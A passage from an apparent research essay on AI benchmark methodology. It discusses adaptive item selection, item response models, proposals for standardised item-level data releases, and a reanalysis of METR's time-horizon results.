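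Choosing items for information doesn't distort the ability estimate the way keeping items that a model failed does, though both favour items that are hard for it. An adaptive test chooses each item before seeing the model's answer and counts the answer either way. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 20 chosen items. It solves about ten, and the fit correctly places its ability at their difficulty. This works because the probability of success on the next item, given the model's ability, doesn't depend on why the test chose it.

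That protection works only if the item properties are right for the new model. Krumdick and colleagues divided models at random rather than by date, so their test doesn't show how well properties estimated from older models work for later ones. The 163 tasks in their data come from 27 benchmarks, so some of the unseen tasks probably closely resembled ones the model had attempted. The list of target tasks also matters, because a test designed to predict scores on existing benchmarks will favour items that resemble them and will measure other kinds of work only by accident.

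### What item-level data would make checkable

Most of these corrections are impossible when developers publish only average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes publishing the items, test conditions, responses and scores in a common format. Its archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some datasets have far too few to test for differential item functioning. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a similar shared repository and fits item response models to three of its datasets.

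Outsiders can check and improve on METR's analysis because its results for individual runs are public. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed those results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They confirmed METR's finding that one shared slope predicts unseen results better than separate slopes, which held on 11 of 12 measures. Predictions improved further when they replaced the assumed straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less extra ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons doubled equally fast below and above 30 minutes, ability would therefore have risen faster above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially.

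Publishing test items makes it easier for developers to train on them. Benchmark builders can instead publish each item's identifier, category and results without its text, much as METR has released run results while keeping most of its tasks private. This is enough information for reweighting, leave-one-out refits and tests for differential item functioning, but not for finding wrong answer keys.

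For analysts to check for selection, builders would also have to release results for the candidate items they discarded, name the models they filtered with, and give the date each item was added. Analysts could then estimate each item's chance of being included and weight the items accordingly. The dates would also let them test for the 2024 acceleration on older items as well as older benchmarks.
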